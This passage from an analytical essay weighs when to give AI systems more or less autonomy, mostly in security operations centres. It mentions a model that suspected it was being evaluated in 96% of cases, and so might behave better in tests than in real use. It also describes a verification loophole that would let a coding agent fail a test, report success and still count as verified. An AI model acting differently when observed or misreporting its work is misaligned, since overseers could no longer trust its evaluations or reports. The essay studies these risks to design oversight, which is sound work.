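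The earlier pilot also handles disagreements better. Whenever a physician and the system disagree, reviewers assess how risky the disagreement was, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). A bare agreement rate counts a slightly weak cream the same as a dangerous combination of drugs.

Utah's contract with Nolla, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), also bars the company's terms of service from excluding its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. Nolla decides how ready the system is before asking to move on, so it helps that the company would also pay for being wrong. However, the contract relaxes only Utah's rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it was unclear whether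 the system needed federal review as a medical device.

### When the evidence stops fitting

A bound from past trials applies to future cases only if those cases resemble the trials. Canale's simulated SOC missed most attacks of new types, and more trials on familiar types would not have revealed this.

Model updates raise the same problem. Kassianik and colleagues saw scores drop between two runs of the same exercise, and nobody can now rerun the tests of the original ChatGPT Health. Resetting the count of trials to zero for each new version would be strictly correct but is probably too harsh, because an update seldom changes everything. A team can also run the new version alongside the old one on live alerts and study the cases where they differ. But if a SOC needs 300 days to test for misses and its supplier replaces the model every few months, it will never finish testing any version.

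Capability scores may also use a standard of success that is too low for unsupervised work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning that they could complete tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, but only half the time. This is weak evidence of how long a task a model can complete 99.9% of the time, which is what matters if nobody will check the work. METR also used tasks with checkable answers, while many alerts never get a checkable answer.

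A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its error rate will be lower in the test than in real use.

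The 96% doesn't show that this happened. A model can suspect a test and still act exactly as it would have otherwise, and one that is just as suspicious during ordinary work may be just as careful there. Comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in use would settle the question. A SOC can partly do this by running the model in shadow mode, where it judges live alerts but nobody acts on its verdicts. The model then sees the same material as it would in real use, but a model that tries to isolate a machine may notice that the machine is still connected.

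### Gates and ways back

If evidence can expire, an organisation needs a way to reduce a system's freedom as well as a test for increasing it. Khan and K S propose five levels for coding agents, from suggesting changes to releasing software unattended. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recalculating an agent's authority whenever the conditions behind it change. The four proposals from 2026 differ most in what takes freedom away:

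| | What earns more freedom | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Sufficient capability and a risk that the company accepts | A decision by the company to step down a level |
| Vallabhaneni and colleagues | For each update, catching a minimum share of known attacks | A switch that returns the SOC to rule-based monitoring |
| Khan and K S | Scores that meet the target for the next level | Automatic demotion when a score gets too bad |
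| Shajari | Evidence that is valid and fits present conditions | A change in those conditions, even if the agent is the same |

The first two rely on a person to notice a problem. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' switch works in under a minute, but somebody has to decide to use it, and the errors that matter most in a SOC are dismissals that nobody sees. Their test for updates is sensible, although they don't state the minimum needed to pass. The system caught 87% of the attack events in their held-out data. If a team tries many updates against the same recorded attacks, one will eventually pass by luck, so the team needs to replace the recordings from time to time.

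Automatic demotion avoids the wait for a decision, but it is only as reliable as the score. Khan and K S want an agent to prove at least 95% of the tasks it reports as finished before it may run sessions that build on each other's work. In their records the figure was 42%. But their prototype counts a task as proven if any check ran after the last edit, because it doesn't record whether the check passed. An agent could fail a test, report success and still count as verified. Khan and K S put this first on their list of improvements. All the data also come from a single developer, and nobody has yet used the levels to promote or demote an agent.

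Shajari's proposal deals most directly with evidence that no longer fits. It separates two conditions that a test result must meet before it can support any authority:

usable at time t = valid at time t AND applicable to the conditions at time t

A trading agent may have passed its tests in a calm market. If the market crashes, those results no longer apply, though they remain valid for calm conditions, so the agent should have less authority. It might get smaller trading limits, need approval for each trade, or only make recommendations. It can regain its authority when conditions return to normal or when it passes tests in a crash.

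Shajari also covers actions already waiting in a queue. Each approval carries the number of the authority state in which it was granted. If an order is approved in state 41 and the agent's authority shrinks before the order goes out, the state becomes 42 and a gateway rejects the order. In a SOC, the same rule could stop an isolation command that an analyst approved before learning that the "attacker" was the company's own scanner.

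The method's weak point is noticing that conditions have changed. Somebody has to list the assumptions behind each test result and monitor them, and a new kind of attack may break an assumption that nobody thought to list. Shajari tested the method only in simulated trading.

Security also differs from trading because unusual conditions may be the attack itself, whereas a trading firm wants its agent to do less in such conditions. A rule that withdraws the model's authority whenever the network looks strange would withdraw it just as delay becomes more harmful. An intruder might even trigger the rule on purpose by making the network look strange. The comparison of harms suggests that some permissions, such as isolating ordinary laptops, should remain in force during an emergency, and that a company should choose them in advance.

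### The case for delegating sooner

Waiting for better evidence also carries a risk. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, though not novel. If intruders can now do more in each hour, waiting for approval allows more damage. In the comparison above, raising the damage during the wait from 20 to 200 per attack raises the break-even harm of a needless isolation from 7.5 to about 23.

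Human error also raises the break-even cost. The comparison generously assumed that reviewers would approve 95% of the attacks and reject 90% of the false alarms. The analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues studied got 83% of their alerts right. If reviewers were right 83% of the time about both attacks and false alarms, they would reject 1.6 of the 9.7 attacks that the model had caught, and the break-even cost would rise to about 20. People who require proof that a model's error rate is below 0.1% rarely require the same proof for human analysts.

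Nolla makes a similar argument for its patients. Some would otherwise wait a long time for a dermatologist or go without treatment, so for them Nolla should be compared with the care they would get without it.

These arguments are good, but they justify less than they appear to. The same National Cyber Security Centre report said that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks the Centre had seen. A company that hasn't installed its updates will gain more from installing them than from a model that isolates machines quickly. The 83% figure also comes from a few analysts working in a hurry, and giving reviewers more time may have fewer drawbacks than removing them. An intruder who learns that a model isolates machines on its own can fake signs of an attack on the machines a company most needs. A cap on how many machines the model may isolate in an hour, or a list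 of those it may never touch, would limit the damage with little downside.

How much speed matters also depends on the action and the hour. 3 a.m. is a good time to let the model isolate a suspicious laptop without approval. The owner is asleep, so a needless isolation does almost no harm before morning, and the analyst who would have to approve it may take an hour to reach. But the file server is busy with backups at that hour. If the model mistakes the backup program Restic for an attacker's tool, disconnecting the server ruins the company's only backup that night.
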